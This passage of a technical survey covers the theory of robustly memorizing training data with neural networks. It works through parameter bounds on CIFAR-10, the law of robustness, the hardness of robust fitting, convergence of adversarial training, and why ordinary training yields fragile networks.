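The count in the last row comes from a projection in Kim and co-authors' first layer, which maps the data to about ρ²d dimensions and must be at least that wide. The projection brings the points closer together, but it keeps the ratio of radius to separation at 5/6 or less, so the balls stay apart. Later layers compare the projected input with one training point at a time, as in the construction of Yu and colleagues. Each comparison needs matrices with about (ρ²d)² entries, so N comparisons need about Nd²ρ⁴ entries.

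For 50,000 images of 3,072 numbers each, the first range of ratios ends at about 1/14,000,000 and the second at 1/277. Any ratio similar to the measured ones falls in the range in the last row.

### A worked case

CIFAR-10 has N = 50,000 training points in dimension d = 3,072. This example uses those values with ρ = 0.3 in ℓ2, which is close to the ratio measured for CIFAR-10 in ℓ∞. At an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, this ratio would mean that the closest pair is 3.33 apart.

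The first layer needs at least 0.3² × 3,072 = 276.5 units, so 277. Each has 3,072 weights and a bias, which makes 851,221 parameters. This figure has no hidden constant, but it is a worst case, and CIFAR-10 may need fewer. The VC term adds almost nothing, since 1.05 × √50,000 is about 234.

The sufficient count is 50,000 × 3,072² × 0.3⁴, or about 3.8 billion. This is larger than the minimum by a factor of Nρ² = 4,500.

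The figure of 3.8 billion leaves out constants that matter at this size, so it doesn't give the size of an actual network. The proof projects the data to 9ρ²d or 600 ln N dimensions, whichever is larger. Here these are about 2,489 and 6,492. The larger exceeds the data's 3,072 dimensions, so the proof skips the projection and uses the original coordinates. The network must then keep all 3,072 coordinates through the layers that process the 50,000 training points, so its matrices have at least 50,000 × 3,072² entries, or 472 billion.

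### When the dimension is at least the number of points

The abstract of the conference version by Kim and colleagues states that their bounds are tight up to logarithmic factors for every ρ when d is comparable to N or larger. This is a stronger claim than the table supports, because the two bounds in the last row still differ by a factor of about ρ²d when N equals d.

One can close this gap for data with few labels by avoiding repeated work. The squared distance from an input x to a training point p_i is

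‖x − p_i‖² = ‖x‖² − 2p_i · x + ‖p_i‖².

Only ‖x‖² is nonlinear in x, and it is the same for every training point. A network can therefore compute it once:

1. The first few layers approximate ‖x‖² with the zigzag functions that the ℓ2 constructions use, and carry x along. The approximation is never too small.
2. The next layer has one unit per training point, which computes σ((2ε − μ)² − ‖x − p_i‖²). In the ball of p_i, this is at least 4ε²(1 − ρ) minus the approximation error. In any ball with a different label it is zero, because every input there is at least 2ε − μ from p_i.
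3. For each label, the network adds up the values of the units for that label, divides the sum by the smallest value that step 2 guarantees, and caps the result at 1. In any ball, the correct label gets exactly 1 and all others get 0.
4. The output layer multiplies each of these numbers by its label and adds them.

The second step has about Nd parameters, and the first has about d² per layer, with a logarithmic number of layers. The total is of order (N + d)d instead of Nd². Adding the projection to ρ²d dimensions in front changes the total to (N + d)ρ²d. When N equals d, this is 2ρ²d², which matches the lower bound up to constants and logarithmic factors.

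If d is larger than N, the network can first project the data onto the subspace that the N training points span. This leaves all distances between training points unchanged and does not enlarge the balls. The rest of the network then works in at most N dimensions, and only the first layer still has d weights per unit. The necessary and the sufficient count are both of order

(ρ²N + 1)d.

Photographs often fall into this case. An image of 224 by 224 colour pixels has d = 150,528, so a set of 50,000 images has three times as many dimensions as points. At ρ = 0.3, a fully connected first layer needs at least 4,500 units, which have about 677 million parameters. This minimum grows in proportion to the number of images, N, until N reaches d.

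### The estimate beside the sizes of trained networks

For the worked case, the rate (N + d)ρ²d gives about 15 million parameters, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. This is about 17 times the minimum, a factor of roughly N/d.

Including the constants makes the network larger, but it still has far fewer than 472 billion parameters. Suppose pixel values lie between 0 and 1, μ is 0.5 and the closest pair is 3.33 apart. Before the approximation error, the output of each training point's unit is then at least 7.8 in that point's ball. Five terms of the zigzag approximation keep the error to at most 3. Without any projection, the layers that compute ‖x‖² have about 360 million parameters and the layer with one unit per training point has 154 million, for a total of about 510 million.

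Storing the training set takes 50,000 × 3,072, or about 154 million, numbers. These are enough to label every ball correctly by giving each input the label of its nearest training point. The layer in the second step is essentially a stored copy of the training set.

Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 often uses wide residual networks, a family of convolutional networks named by their depth and widening factor. For example, WRN-28-10 has depth 28 and is ten times as wide as the basic design. The experiments in *Understanding Local Robustness of Deep Neural Networks under Natural Variations* reduce the widening factor from 10 to 2 to save parameters and training time. The table lists the sizes of such networks, counted from their layers, among the estimates for the worked case.

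| Network or bound | Parameters |
|---|---|
| VC term, before constants | 234 |
| Minimum for a fully connected first layer | 851,221 |
| WRN-28-2 | 1.5 million |
| Rate (N + d)ρ²d, before constants and logarithms | 15 million |
| WRN-28-10 | 36.5 million |
| WRN-34-10 | 46 million |
| Numbers in the training set | 154 million |
| WRN-70-16 | 267 million |
| Network that computes ‖x‖² once, without projection | 510 million |
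| Rate Nd²ρ⁴, before constants and logarithms | 3.8 billion |
| Network that compares one point at a time, without projection | at least 472 billion |

The bounds do not rule out any of the trained networks, because the minimum of 851,221 applies to networks with fully connected first layers, and the trained networks have convolutional ones. The sufficient counts also concern a different architecture, so they do not show that a network of 36.5 million parameters is large enough. Experiments are needed to determine whether trained networks of these sizes fit their data robustly.

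### The same calculation in ℓ∞

CIFAR-10 and SVHN have images of the same size, and experiments usually use the same ℓ∞ radius, 8/255, for both, but their first-layer minimums are very different. With this unrounded radius, ρ is 0.30 for CIFAR-10, and the bound ρ²d gives 270 units and about 830,000 parameters. For SVHN, ρ is 0.67. Because this is above 1/2, the ℓ∞ bound requires all 3,072 units, which have 9.4 million parameters. On MNIST, increasing the radius from 0.1 to 0.3 raises the minimum from 58 units to all 784.

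The sufficient counts are also higher. The projection of Kim and colleagues works in ℓ∞ only for ratios below 1/√d, which is 0.018 here. Above that, one can use the ℓ∞ network of Yu and colleagues. For 50,000 images of 3,072 numbers, it has about 1.2 billion nonzero parameters, or about 2.8 trillion counting zeros. The shortcut of computing ‖x‖² once is unavailable because the ℓ∞ distance can't be expanded that way.

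Even when the requirement is in ℓ∞, also measuring the smallest ℓ2 distance between points with different labels may avoid this problem. A cube of half-width 8/255 in 3,072 dimensions fits inside an ℓ2 ball of radius 1.74. If the smallest distance is more than 3.48, the balls around points with different labels do not overlap, and a network built for ℓ2 radius 1.74 is also correct on all the cubes.

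### Counting only nonzero parameters

If only nonzero parameters count, the ℓ2 lower bound loses its first-layer term. In the worked case, this leaves 234 from the VC term, ignoring constants, and one weight for each of the 3,072 inputs. Kim and colleagues show that on the order of Ndρ² + d nonzero parameters are enough for ratios above 1/(5√d). In the worked case, that is about 14 million, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

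The bounds, a few thousand and 14 million, are thus much further apart than those for the full count. The projection's constants also matter here. Without the projection, the network that computes ‖x‖² once has about 154 million nonzero parameters, nearly all in the layer with one unit per training point.

### Data with fewer effective dimensions

The pixels of a photograph are strongly correlated, so a few hundred directions may capture most of the variation between images. If the data lie exactly in a subspace of r dimensions, an ℓ2 network can project onto that subspace without loss. The minimum width of the first layer then falls from ρ²d to ρ²r units. With r = 500 and ρ = 0.3, that is 45 units and about 138,000 parameters.

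Real images lie only near such a subspace, so projecting them shortens some distances, and the closest pair may change. To check whether a given r is large enough:

1. Project the training set onto its r leading principal components, the orthogonal directions in which it varies most.
2. Search again for the closest pair with different labels, and halve its distance to get a new separation ε′.
3. Compare μ with ε′. The projection does not enlarge the balls, so a robust network exists behind this first layer if μ is less than ε′.

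Suppose that projecting to 500 dimensions shortens the smallest distance from 3.33 to 2.5. At a radius of 0.5, the ratio ρ rises from 0.3 to 0.4, still well below 1. The projection adds about 1.5 million parameters, but the layer with one unit per training point shrinks from 154 million parameters to 25 million. The smallest r that passes the test makes this layer smallest, but ρ is then close to 1 in the projected space, and the weights after the projection must be large.

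## What a robust fit does not guarantee

Correct labels on every robustness ball do not guarantee that the network's output changes slowly everywhere. They also do not guarantee robustness on new data, which means that the network labels a fresh example correctly even after an attacker moves the example by up to μ.

The output of Yu and colleagues' cube network is steep between balls when ρ is close to 1, and the network gives label 1 to every input far from the training data. If every image in a balanced ten-class test set lay well outside the training balls, the network would label them all 1 and be right on 10%, despite a perfect robust fit.

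### A fit with the smallest possible slope

The Lipschitz constant of a function f is the greatest rate at which its output can change, measured as |f(x) − f(x′)| divided by the distance between x and x′. Limiting it is one way to make a classifier correct throughout a ball around each training point. Suppose the labels are −1 and 1, the sign of the output decides the label, and f equals the label at every training point. If the Lipschitz constant is at most 1/μ, the output changes by less than 1 at any distance below μ from a training point, so its sign stays correct.

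The constant cannot be lower than 1/ε, because the closest pair with different labels is 2ε apart and the output has to change by 2 between them. Yu and colleagues build a network that attains exactly 1/ε in ℓ∞. For an input x, it finds the nearest training point p_i, with label y_i, and returns

f(x) = y_i · σ(1 − ‖x − p_i‖∞/ε).

The graph has a pyramid at each training point, pointing up for label 1 and down for label −1, and each pyramid reaches zero at distance ε from its centre. Pyramids with different labels cannot overlap because their centres are at least 2ε apart.

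The same weights work at every radius below ε, whereas the cube network needs new weights for each radius. The network has O(Nd log d) nonzero parameters. The log d factor comes from the pairwise comparisons that find the largest of the d coordinate differences.

Close to the maximum radius, the output has the correct sign but is close to zero. At distance μ from a training point, its absolute value can be as small as 1 − ρ, which is 0.01 at ρ = 0.99. The output is exactly zero outside all the pyramids, so the network gives no label there. With the ℓ∞ separation measured for CIFAR-10, this happens to any new image more than 0.106 from every training image.

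### Why two layers are not always enough

Yu and colleagues prove that a network with one hidden layer cannot always achieve the minimum slope. Their example is again the origin and the d basis vectors, now with labels 1 and −1. The minimum slope is 2, since ε = 1/2.

1. Take an input x whose coordinates all lie between 0 and 1/2, and let x_k be the largest. Its ℓ∞ distance is x_k from the origin and 1 − x_k from e_k.
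2. The output has to fall by 2 between the origin and e_k. The two distances add up to 1, so with a slope of at most 2 the output must fall at the full rate over both. This gives f(x) = 1 − 2x_k.
3. On this small cube, f is therefore 1 minus twice the largest coordinate. That function has creases where the two largest coordinates are equal, and it is linear elsewhere.
4. With one hidden layer, every crease runs along an entire hyperplane. But the crease at x₁ = x₂ has to stop where x₃ becomes the largest coordinate, so no such network exists in three or more dimensions.

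Keeping the slope low can also require more width than labeling the balls correctly. Yu and colleagues place copies of this dataset far apart and show that, with one hidden layer, 4d units per copy are enough to label the balls correctly at any radius below the maximum. A slope very close to the minimum requires a separate unit for each pair of coordinates, or d(d − 1)/2 per copy. For 784 pixels, that is 306,936 units per copy instead of 3,136. But at that dimension the proof covers only slopes within one part in 100 million of the minimum, so slightly steeper networks might be much narrower.

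### The law of robustness

The *law of robustness* also relates slope to size, but it applies to typical data instead of the worst dataset, and it concerns the network's slope, not whether labels change inside the balls. For random inputs with noisy labels, Bubeck and Sellke (2021) prove in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* that any network whose training error is below the noise level has an ℓ2 Lipschitz constant of at least about √(Nd/P), up to logarithmic factors. A constant slope therefore requires about Nd parameters. The inputs must satisfy isoperimetry, which means that any function of bounded slope is nearly constant on most of them, as happens for uniformly random points on a high-dimensional sphere. A fixed function of slope L then fits N random labels with probability at most about e^(−Nd/L²). Since P parameters describe only about e^P distinguishable functions,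 a fit is likely only if P is at least about Nd/L². A smaller network must be steep somewhere, but this can be in the gaps between balls, where the output is unrestricted. The law also assumes that the weights grow at most polynomially with N and d, which excludes the networks that pack many labels into one weight.

Bubeck and Sellke show that the law fails for three-layer networks with unlimited weights. Shmalo (2026) proves in *A Law of Robustness for Two-Layer Neural Networks with Arbitrary Weights* that it still holds for two layers. A two-layer ReLU network with m hidden units has a slope of at least about √(N/m), up to one logarithmic factor, however large its weights. Shmalo also constructs a two-layer network with 2N hidden units and a constant slope for well-separated data in high dimensions. This is consistent with Yu and colleagues' impossibility result, which concerns slopes almost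 exactly at the minimum.

Slope is a poor measure of a classifier's robustness, because multiplying the output by 1,000 multiplies the slope by 1,000 without changing any label. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the average distance from an input to the decision boundary. It shows that when P is at least N and d is large, this average is at most about √(P/(Nd)) for a classifier that fits noisy training labels better than any classifier in its family can predict new ones. Even when the average is large, some inputs can be very close to the boundary.

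The law is weak at realistic sizes. The version in *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) has an explicit factor of 1/512. For 50,000 Gaussian inputs of 3,072 numbers each, it guarantees a slope above 1 only for networks with fewer than about 600 parameters, even ignoring the logarithmic factor. The law also does not directly concern new data. Bubeck and Sellke describe the relation between training error, slope and robust error on new data as an open problem. *Does Order Matter* (2026) connects these quantities for overfitted models, but its lower bound on the slope of the robust loss is of order N^(1/d), which is about 1.004 for the same number and size of inputs.

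### Whole regions instead of samples

To be robust on new data, a network must label every point correctly in the balls around nearly all the inputs that can occur, not just around N of them. Li and colleagues model two classes as regions A and B of the unit cube that are at least 2ε apart. They measure the robust test error, the share of new examples that an attacker can make the network mislabel.

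A robust classifier always exists for such regions. One example is

f(x) = (dist(x, B) − dist(x, A)) / (dist(x, A) + dist(x, B)),

which is positive when x is closer to A. Its Lipschitz constant is at most 1/ε, the same as for the pyramid network. The obstacle is the size of a network that computes a suitable function. Li and colleagues show that about ((1 − ρ)ε)^(−d) parameters are enough at ratio ρ. They also prove that some regions require a number exponential in d, even if a single hyperplane separates the two classes.

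The proof for ℓ∞ goes as follows:

1. Let K be 1/(2ε), rounded down. Lay out a grid of K^(d−1) positions in the first d − 1 coordinates, with neighbours at least 2ε apart.
2. Assign each position an arbitrary label, and put one point there. Its last coordinate is slightly above 1/2 if the label is 1 and slightly below 1/2 if the label is −1.
3. The hyperplane at 1/2 separates the classes. The classes are also at least 2ε apart, because no two points share a position.
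4. An attacker moves the last coordinate to exactly 1/2. The input then reveals only the position, so a robust network has to know the label of every position.
5. Since the labels are arbitrary, the networks shatter all K^(d−1) positions.

Networks for different labellings may have different architectures, but a single network with on the order of P³ parameters can contain every network with at most P parameters. Its VC dimension is at most of order P⁶, so P must be at least of order K^((d−1)/6). A counting argument extends this bound to networks that mislabel up to 10% of the positions.

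For images of 784 pixels and ε = 0.1, the grid has about 10⁵⁴⁷ positions, and the bound on P is of order 10⁹¹. Robustly fitting N samples from the same regions takes only about Nd nonzero parameters, up to logarithmic factors.

This is the earlier memorization argument with K^(d−1) points instead of N. It shows that separation alone does not prevent a region from containing exponentially many unrelated labels. It does not show that photographs of cats and dogs are labeled this way. The hyperplane in step 3 makes ordinary classification easy, so the large number of parameters is due entirely to robustness. Li and colleagues show that without the hyperplane, some separated regions require exponentially many parameters even for ordinary classification.

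### Data on a low-dimensional surface

Real images probably occupy a small part of the cube. Li and colleagues therefore also consider data on a manifold, a curved surface of k dimensions inside the d-dimensional space. Under some conditions on the shape of the manifold, a network with about

(√d/((1 − ρ)ε))^(k′)

parameters is robust on all of it, where k′ is of order k log d. The exponent thus depends mainly on k instead of d. Their lower bound, of order (2ε√(d/k))^(−k/2), is still exponential in k when ε is small enough.

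These bounds are of little use for MNIST. Li and colleagues cite evidence that its digits have about ten intrinsic dimensions. With k = 10, d = 784 and the measured ε of 0.369, the lower bound is less than one parameter, and it starts to grow with k only when ε is below about 0.056. The upper bound is about 10¹³⁴ parameters if the hidden constant in k′ is 1. The upper bound also covers only attacks that stay on the manifold, and most changes to individual pixels move an image off it.

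### Why robustness need not require more examples

Even if a robust network needs exponentially many parameters, it does not necessarily need exponentially many training examples, as two results from 2026 show. Take a family of classifiers with VC dimension v, and suppose that one of them has no robust errors on the data distribution. In ordinary learning, N examples are enough to reduce the error on new data to order v/N. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, and Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, independently proved that the robust error can fall at the same rate, for every distribution and every set of allowed perturbations. The best previous bound on the number of examples was exponential in v.

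A single classifier that robustly fits the training data may still have high robust error on new data. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro showed in 2019 that for some families of classifiers with VC dimension 1, no method that outputs a member of the family can guarantee low robust error, however many examples it receives. The new methods fit many classifiers robustly to random subsets of the data and combine them by vote.

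Hanneke and Shaeiri's proof bounds the number q of training examples that the vote would get wrong if they had been left out of training. For each such example, let z be an input in its ball that the vote mislabels.

1. At least half of the fits trained without the example are wrong at z.
2. It follows that at least 1/16 of all subsets produce fits that are wrong at q/5 or more of these inputs.
3. A family with VC dimension v produces at most about (2.72q/v)^v patterns of errors on q inputs, so many of those subsets share one pattern.
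4. A fit is correct on the balls of its own training examples. Every subset with that pattern must therefore omit the same q/5 or more examples, and at most a fraction 2^(−q/5) of subsets do.
5. These two counts are compatible only if q is at most 60v.

An omitted example is statistically the same as a new one, so the expected robust error is at most of order v/N.

The theorem takes the family as given, whereas Li and colleagues ask whether a family of small networks contains a robust classifier. If it doesn't, training on more examples cannot produce one. A family that contains a robust classifier for every labelling of the grid has a VC dimension of at least K^(d−1), so in the worst case even ordinary learning with that family takes exponentially many examples. Hyperplanes, a different and much smaller family, classify the unperturbed grid with far fewer examples.

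The vote can also be much larger than any one of its members. Montasser's method needs a number of fits proportional to the *dual VC dimension*, which can be as high as 2^(v+1) − 1. Montasser proves that for some families, no method that relies on robust fitting can succeed with fewer fits, however many examples it has. But for hyperplanes and many other natural families, the dual dimension is close to v or polynomial in it.

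For a certain mixture of Gaussians, learning to be robust in ℓ∞ takes at least order √d times as many examples as ordinary learning. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) cites this result from 2018.

If an architecture can memorize every dataset of N points, v is at least N, so the v/N rate guarantees nothing about new data. Any assurance has to come from something else, such as structure in the data, a training method that favors certain fits, or a test on held-out examples.

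## Whether an algorithm can find such a network

The constructions so far compute a network's weights directly from the training data. Training instead starts from random weights and changes them in small steps, and it may never reach a robust network even when one exists.

### Two hidden units are enough to make the problem hard

Yu and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether a network of depth 2 and width 2 can robustly memorize a given dataset at a given ℓ∞ radius. A polynomial-time algorithm for this problem would yield one for every problem whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time. Most computer scientists believe no such algorithm exists.

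The proof turns a logic problem into a dataset. The problem has d true-or-false variables and a list of clauses, each containing six variables or negated variables. A solution makes at least one of the six entries in every clause true. The proof uses a version called reversible 6-SAT, in which swapping true and false throughout a solution gives another solution, so every solution also makes at least one entry in every clause false. Nimrod Megiddo proved in 1988 that this version is still NP-hard.

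The dataset has one coordinate per variable and a robustness radius just under 1/2:

- On each coordinate axis, the points at d and −d have label 1, and the points at 2d and −2d have label 2.
- Each clause adds a point with label 1. Its coordinate is d/4 for a variable in the clause, −d/4 for a negated variable and 0 for the rest.

A solution to the logic problem gives a robust network. Let v have entry 1 for each true variable and −1 for each false one. The hidden units are σ(v·x − 1.5d) and σ(−v·x − 1.5d), so the output rises only where |v·x| is above 1.5d. Within one ball, v·x varies by less than d/2 from its value at the centre. At the centres, v·x is ±d for axis points with label 1 and ±2d for those with label 2, so the threshold separates their balls. At a clause point with t true entries, v·x is (d/4)(2t − 6). If t is from 1 to 5, this is between −d and d, so the whole ball gets label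 1. If all six entries are true or all six are false, the clause point lies on the threshold and part of its ball gets label 2.

Yu and co-authors also prove the converse, that in any robust two-unit network the signs of one unit's weights solve the logic problem. In one of the proof's two cases, the radius forces all of this unit's weights to have nearly the same absolute value, so only their signs can vary, which leaves 2ᵈ combinations. The balls in this dataset are far apart, since ε is d/2 and ρ is just under 1/d, so the problem is hard even at a small robustness ratio.

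This is consistent with the polynomial-time construction, in which the network grows with the dataset and a robust fit always exists. With two hidden units, most datasets have no robust fit, and it is hard to tell which ones do.

Trained networks fall between these extremes, with an architecture that is fixed in advance but has millions of parameters. Yu and colleagues leave open whether the problem is NP-hard for general architectures, and note that the known hardness results for ordinary memorization also cover only small networks. Such results are a poor guide to practice. Finding the best weights for even a single ReLU unit is NP-hard, yet gradient descent routinely fits large networks to their training data.

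### Adversarial training converges in very wide networks

In each step of adversarial training, an attack algorithm searches the ball around each training point for an input with a high loss. The loss measures how far the network's output is from the label. A gradient step then changes the weights to reduce the loss on those inputs. The aim is a low *robust loss*, which is the highest loss in each ball, averaged over the training points.

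Gao and colleagues proved that this procedure converges if the network is wide enough. Their argument works as follows:

1. While the weights of a very wide network stay near their random starting values, its output is almost linear in the weights. If the loss is convex in the output, it is then almost convex in the weights.
2. Suppose that some weights W* near the start have a low robust loss. On any inputs that the attack picks, the loss of W* is at most its robust loss. If the current weights do worse than that on the attacked inputs, a small gradient step moves them closer to W*.
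3. The distance to W* cannot fall below zero, so this cannot go on forever. At some step, the loss on the attacked inputs is at most τ above the robust loss of W*, where τ is a chosen tolerance.

The attack used in training does not have to find the worst input in each ball, but if it doesn't, the guarantee covers only that attack, and a stronger one might still succeed.

The required widths are very large. For a ReLU network with H trained layers, the width must be of order R⁹H¹⁶/τ⁷ and at least of order d², where R limits how far the weights may move. With R = 1, H = 2 and τ = 0.1, the first expression is about 655 billion. The algorithm must also pull the weights back whenever they leave the permitted region, a step that practitioners omit. For two layers and a smooth activation function, Gao and colleagues don't need this step, and a width of order R⁴/τ² is enough.

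Neither theorem shows that good weights W* exist near the initial weights. Gao et al. derive this from a further assumption about what infinitely wide networks can represent, without giving a value for R. For one activation function, the square of the ReLU, they prove it with an explicit width that grows like (1/τ)^(d+1), which is 10⁷⁸⁵ units for 784 pixels and τ = 0.1.

Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues (2020), in *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training*, removed the exponential dependence on d. They train only the first-layer weights of a two-layer ReLU network and do not pull them back. The training points and the perturbed inputs all lie on the unit sphere. If D is the smallest distance between any two training points, whatever their labels, the required width is polynomial in d and in

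(N/τ)^(1/γ), where γ = D(D − 2μ).

The exponent comes from the proof that good weights exist near the initial weights. The target function is the sum of y_i · q(p_i · x) over the training points p_i, where q is a polynomial and q(p_i · x) is close to 1 when x is in the ball of p_i and close to 0 when x is in any other ball. On the unit sphere, p_i · x equals 1 minus half the squared distance between p_i and x, so it is at least 1 − μ²/2 in the ball of p_i and at most 1 − (D − μ)²/2 in any other ball. These values differ by γ/2, and q has to fall from near 1 to near 0 between them. A narrower gap requires a polynomial of higher degree, and the width grows exponentially with the degree.

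For random points on the sphere, D is about 1.22, and the exponent 1/γ is only 0.73 at a radius of 1/20. Real images can be much closer together. If the closest two points have different labels, D is 2ε and γ is 4ε²(1 − ρ). In the worked case for CIFAR-10, the closest pair is 3.33 apart and ρ is 0.3. Images of 3,072 pixel values between 0 and 1 can have norms up to 55, so scaling them to fit the sphere can shrink that distance to about 0.05, which raises the exponent to about 570.

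Near-duplicates with the same label also make γ small, although they do not worsen the size bounds. Zhang and colleagues suggest leaving out the few points that are too close to others and accepting possible errors on them.

A low average loss is also weaker than robust memorization, because the network may still misclassify a few points. With labels −1 and 1 and the absolute error as the loss, one point with the wrong sign adds at least 1/N to the average, so τ must be below 1/N to rule out every error. For N = 50,000 and 1/γ = 570, (N/τ)^(1/γ) then has more than 5,000 digits.

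The table compares these widths with the width at which a robust network is known to exist. It omits constants and logarithmic factors, except in the last row.

| Result | Network | Trained? | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | ReLU, H trained layers | yes, with weights pulled back | R⁹H¹⁶/τ⁷, at least d² |
| Gao and colleagues | two layers, smooth activation | yes | R⁴/τ² |
| Gao and colleagues | two layers, squared ReLU | yes | (1/τ)^(d+1) |
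| Zhang and colleagues | two layers, ReLU | yes | polynomial in d and (N/τ)^(1/γ) |
| Egosi and colleagues | ReLU, about Nd layers | no | d + 6 |

For CIFAR-10, Egosi and colleagues' width of d + 6 is 3,078. Their network is far deeper than the others, so the comparison is rough, but depth alone does not explain a gap of thousands of digits. Most of the gap comes from the proof method, which requires the weights to stay close to their random initial values. The theorems give widths that are enough for convergence and do not show that narrower networks fail.

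### Ordinary training can miss robust networks that exist

Ordinary training reduces the loss at the unperturbed training points. Three papers compare the networks it finds with more robust networks for the same data. None uses adversarial training, and all measure perturbations in the ℓ2 norm.

They study two-layer networks and gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. For labels −1 and 1 and the usual logistic loss, earlier work by Lyu and Li and by Ji and Telgarsky describes where gradient flow ends up. Once a ReLU network labels every training point correctly, its weights keep growing, but their proportions settle down. They approach a stationary point of the following problem: minimize the sum of squared weights, subject to y_i · f(p_i) ≥ 1 at every training point. (A stationary point meets the first-order conditions for a minimum but need not be one.)

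For a linear classifier without a bias, the smallest weights also give the greatest distance between the training points and the decision boundary. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) shows that this can fail badly with two layers. The data are N nearly orthogonal points at distance √d from the origin. If each label has a constant share of the points, then at every stationary point a single vector of length of order √(d/N) changes the network's prediction on every point when it is subtracted from the points with label 1 and added to those with label −1. But if no two points have an inner product above cd in absolute value, some network with N units withstands every perturbation of length up to (1 − c)√d/4.

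An example with 100 exactly orthogonal points in 784 dimensions, half with each label, shows where the difference comes from. The points are 28 from the origin and 39.6 from each other, so ε is 19.8. Two networks both output exactly y_i at every p_i:

- The first has one unit per point and computes the sum of y_i · σ(2p_i · x/d − 1). Each unit is active only near its own point, and the labels survive every perturbation shorter than 14, which is ρ = 0.71.
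- The second has only two units. One adds up p_i · x/d over all points with label 1, the other does the same for label −1, and the output is the difference between the units. A perturbation of length √(784/100) = 2.8 brings the output to zero, which is ρ = 0.14.

The second network is fragile because a perturbation can move the input a little in all 100 directions at once, and the small effects add up. But its weights are much smaller. Half the sum of their squares is about 0.5, compared with about 100 for the first network, when the two layers are scaled to minimize this sum. The theorem is more general than this comparison because it covers every stationary point and every width.

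The result applies directly to robust memorization because the flipped points are the training points. Its main limitation is dataset size, since N can be at most about d/3 even for exactly orthogonal points, and only of order √d/log d for random directions. In experiments, Vardi and colleagues found that the same perturbation also changed almost all the labels in datasets much larger than d.

Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) removed this limitation in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* by considering clusters instead of single points. The data come from k Gaussian clusters whose centres are nearly orthogonal and at distance √d from the origin, and all points in a cluster share a label. The number of training points can be far larger than d, although the number of clusters cannot. Some network with k units labels nearly all new inputs correctly and withstands perturbations of size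 up to √d/8. Gradient flow also leads to a network that labels nearly all new inputs correctly, but if each label has a constant fraction of the clusters, a perturbation of order √(d/k) changes the label this network gives to nearly all of them.

This again holds at every width, so adding units does not help. If the clusters are tight, the simple rule of giving each input the label of its nearest training point withstands perturbations of order √d, which makes it much more robust than the trained network.

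Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, changed the activation function instead of the training. Their data have K tight clusters around orthogonal centres of length 1. They replace each unit's output σ(w · x) by

σ(w · x)ᵖ / ‖w‖^(p−1).

At p = 1 this is the ordinary ReLU. A higher p reduces the response to inputs that are not well aligned with w. A classifier with ReLU units that point in the average direction of each class withstands perturbations up to about 1/√K, while one with p ≥ 2 and a unit for each cluster withstands perturbations up to about √2/2. The cluster centres are √2 apart, so no classifier can withstand perturbations larger than half that distance, √2/2. For K = 100 clusters, the two radii are about 0.1 and 0.71.

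The power helps because it stops small changes from adding up. Suppose an attacker spreads a perturbation of length b evenly over the directions of n clusters with the other label. With one unit per cluster, those units together contribute √n · b when p = 1 but only b² when p = 2, however large n is. The robust networks of Vardi and colleagues and of Frei and colleagues get the same effect from negative biases, which keep a unit at zero until the input is close to that unit's point or cluster.

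Min and Vidal's robustness theorem concerns these two explicit classifiers. They conjecture that gradient flow finds the first with ReLU units and the second when p is 3 or somewhat larger, and they support this with a partial analysis and experiments. If p is too large, nearly all outputs and gradients vanish and training stalls.

| Result | Data | A robust classifier withstands | Gradient flow gives a network that fails at |
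|---|---|---|---|
| Vardi and colleagues | N nearly orthogonal points of norm √d | (1 − c)√d/4 | order √(d/N) |
| Frei and colleagues | k clusters with centres of norm √d | √d/8 | order √(d/k) |
| Min and Vidal | K clusters with centres of norm 1 | about √2/2 | about 1/√K (conjectured) |

On the same data where ordinary training provably ends in a fragile network, adversarial training of a wide enough network provably reaches a low loss against its own attack, at least for perturbations that stay on the sphere. This follows from the theorem of Zhang and colleagues, for which nearly orthogonal points are an easy case. Scaled to fit the theorem's sphere, such points are about 1.22 apart, and at ρ = 0.35 the exponent 1/γ is close to 1.

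More recently, Gao, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Feature Compression Is the Root Cause of Adversarial Fragility in Neural Networks* that the smallest perturbation that changes a network's output can be only 1/√d the size of the one needed to change the optimal classifier's output. For colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, that is a factor of 388. They report that trained networks, including some for ImageNet, closely match the theory.

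The same factor of √d appears in the results above. When the number of orthogonal training points is proportional to d, Vardi and colleagues' perturbation has constant length, while a robust network withstands one of order √d. But showing that networks can be this fragile doesn't prove that every network is, and adversarial training directly penalizes this kind of fragility.

### How adversarial training memorizes noise

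In the convergence theorems, the weights barely move, so the network learns almost no new features. Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, analyse training where the features change. They want to explain *robust overfitting*, in which accuracy under attack keeps rising on the training data but starts to fall on new data.

They trace it to training examples that a given architecture cannot learn robustly. On CIFAR-10, the number of images that all 60 robustly trained models misclassified fell from 8,979 for MobileNet-V2, a small architecture, to 1,559 for WRN-34-10.

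In their mathematical model, each input consists of several patches. One patch carries a signal that reveals the label, and the others contain random noise. Most examples carry a signal u that the network can detect. A few carry a different signal v, and Lee and Chung constrain every first-layer weight vector to be orthogonal to v, so the network cannot detect it, as in the null-space problem. But the noise still distinguishes the training examples, so the network can fit them all.

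Adversarial training also penalizes errors on the examples with signal v. The network can reduce its loss on them only by aligning its weights with their noise. The training attack in this model changes only the signal patch, so the memorized noise stays intact and the fit appears robust. As training continues, the response to noise comes to exceed the response to u, and robust accuracy falls even on new examples that carry the detectable signal. Very few undetectable examples are enough to cause this, between a constant number and about log d.

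The paper's main application is *adversarial distillation*, in which a network learns from the output probabilities of a robust teacher network instead of fixed labels. Lee and Chung prove that a teacher that is confident on the undetectable examples causes the same memorization, even if its predictions are correct. As the teacher's confidence approaches certainty, the distillation loss becomes the ordinary adversarial training loss. A teacher that gives both labels equal probability on those examples prevents this memorization, because the loss is then lowest at an output of zero, which is roughly where the output of a network that cannot detect the signal starts.

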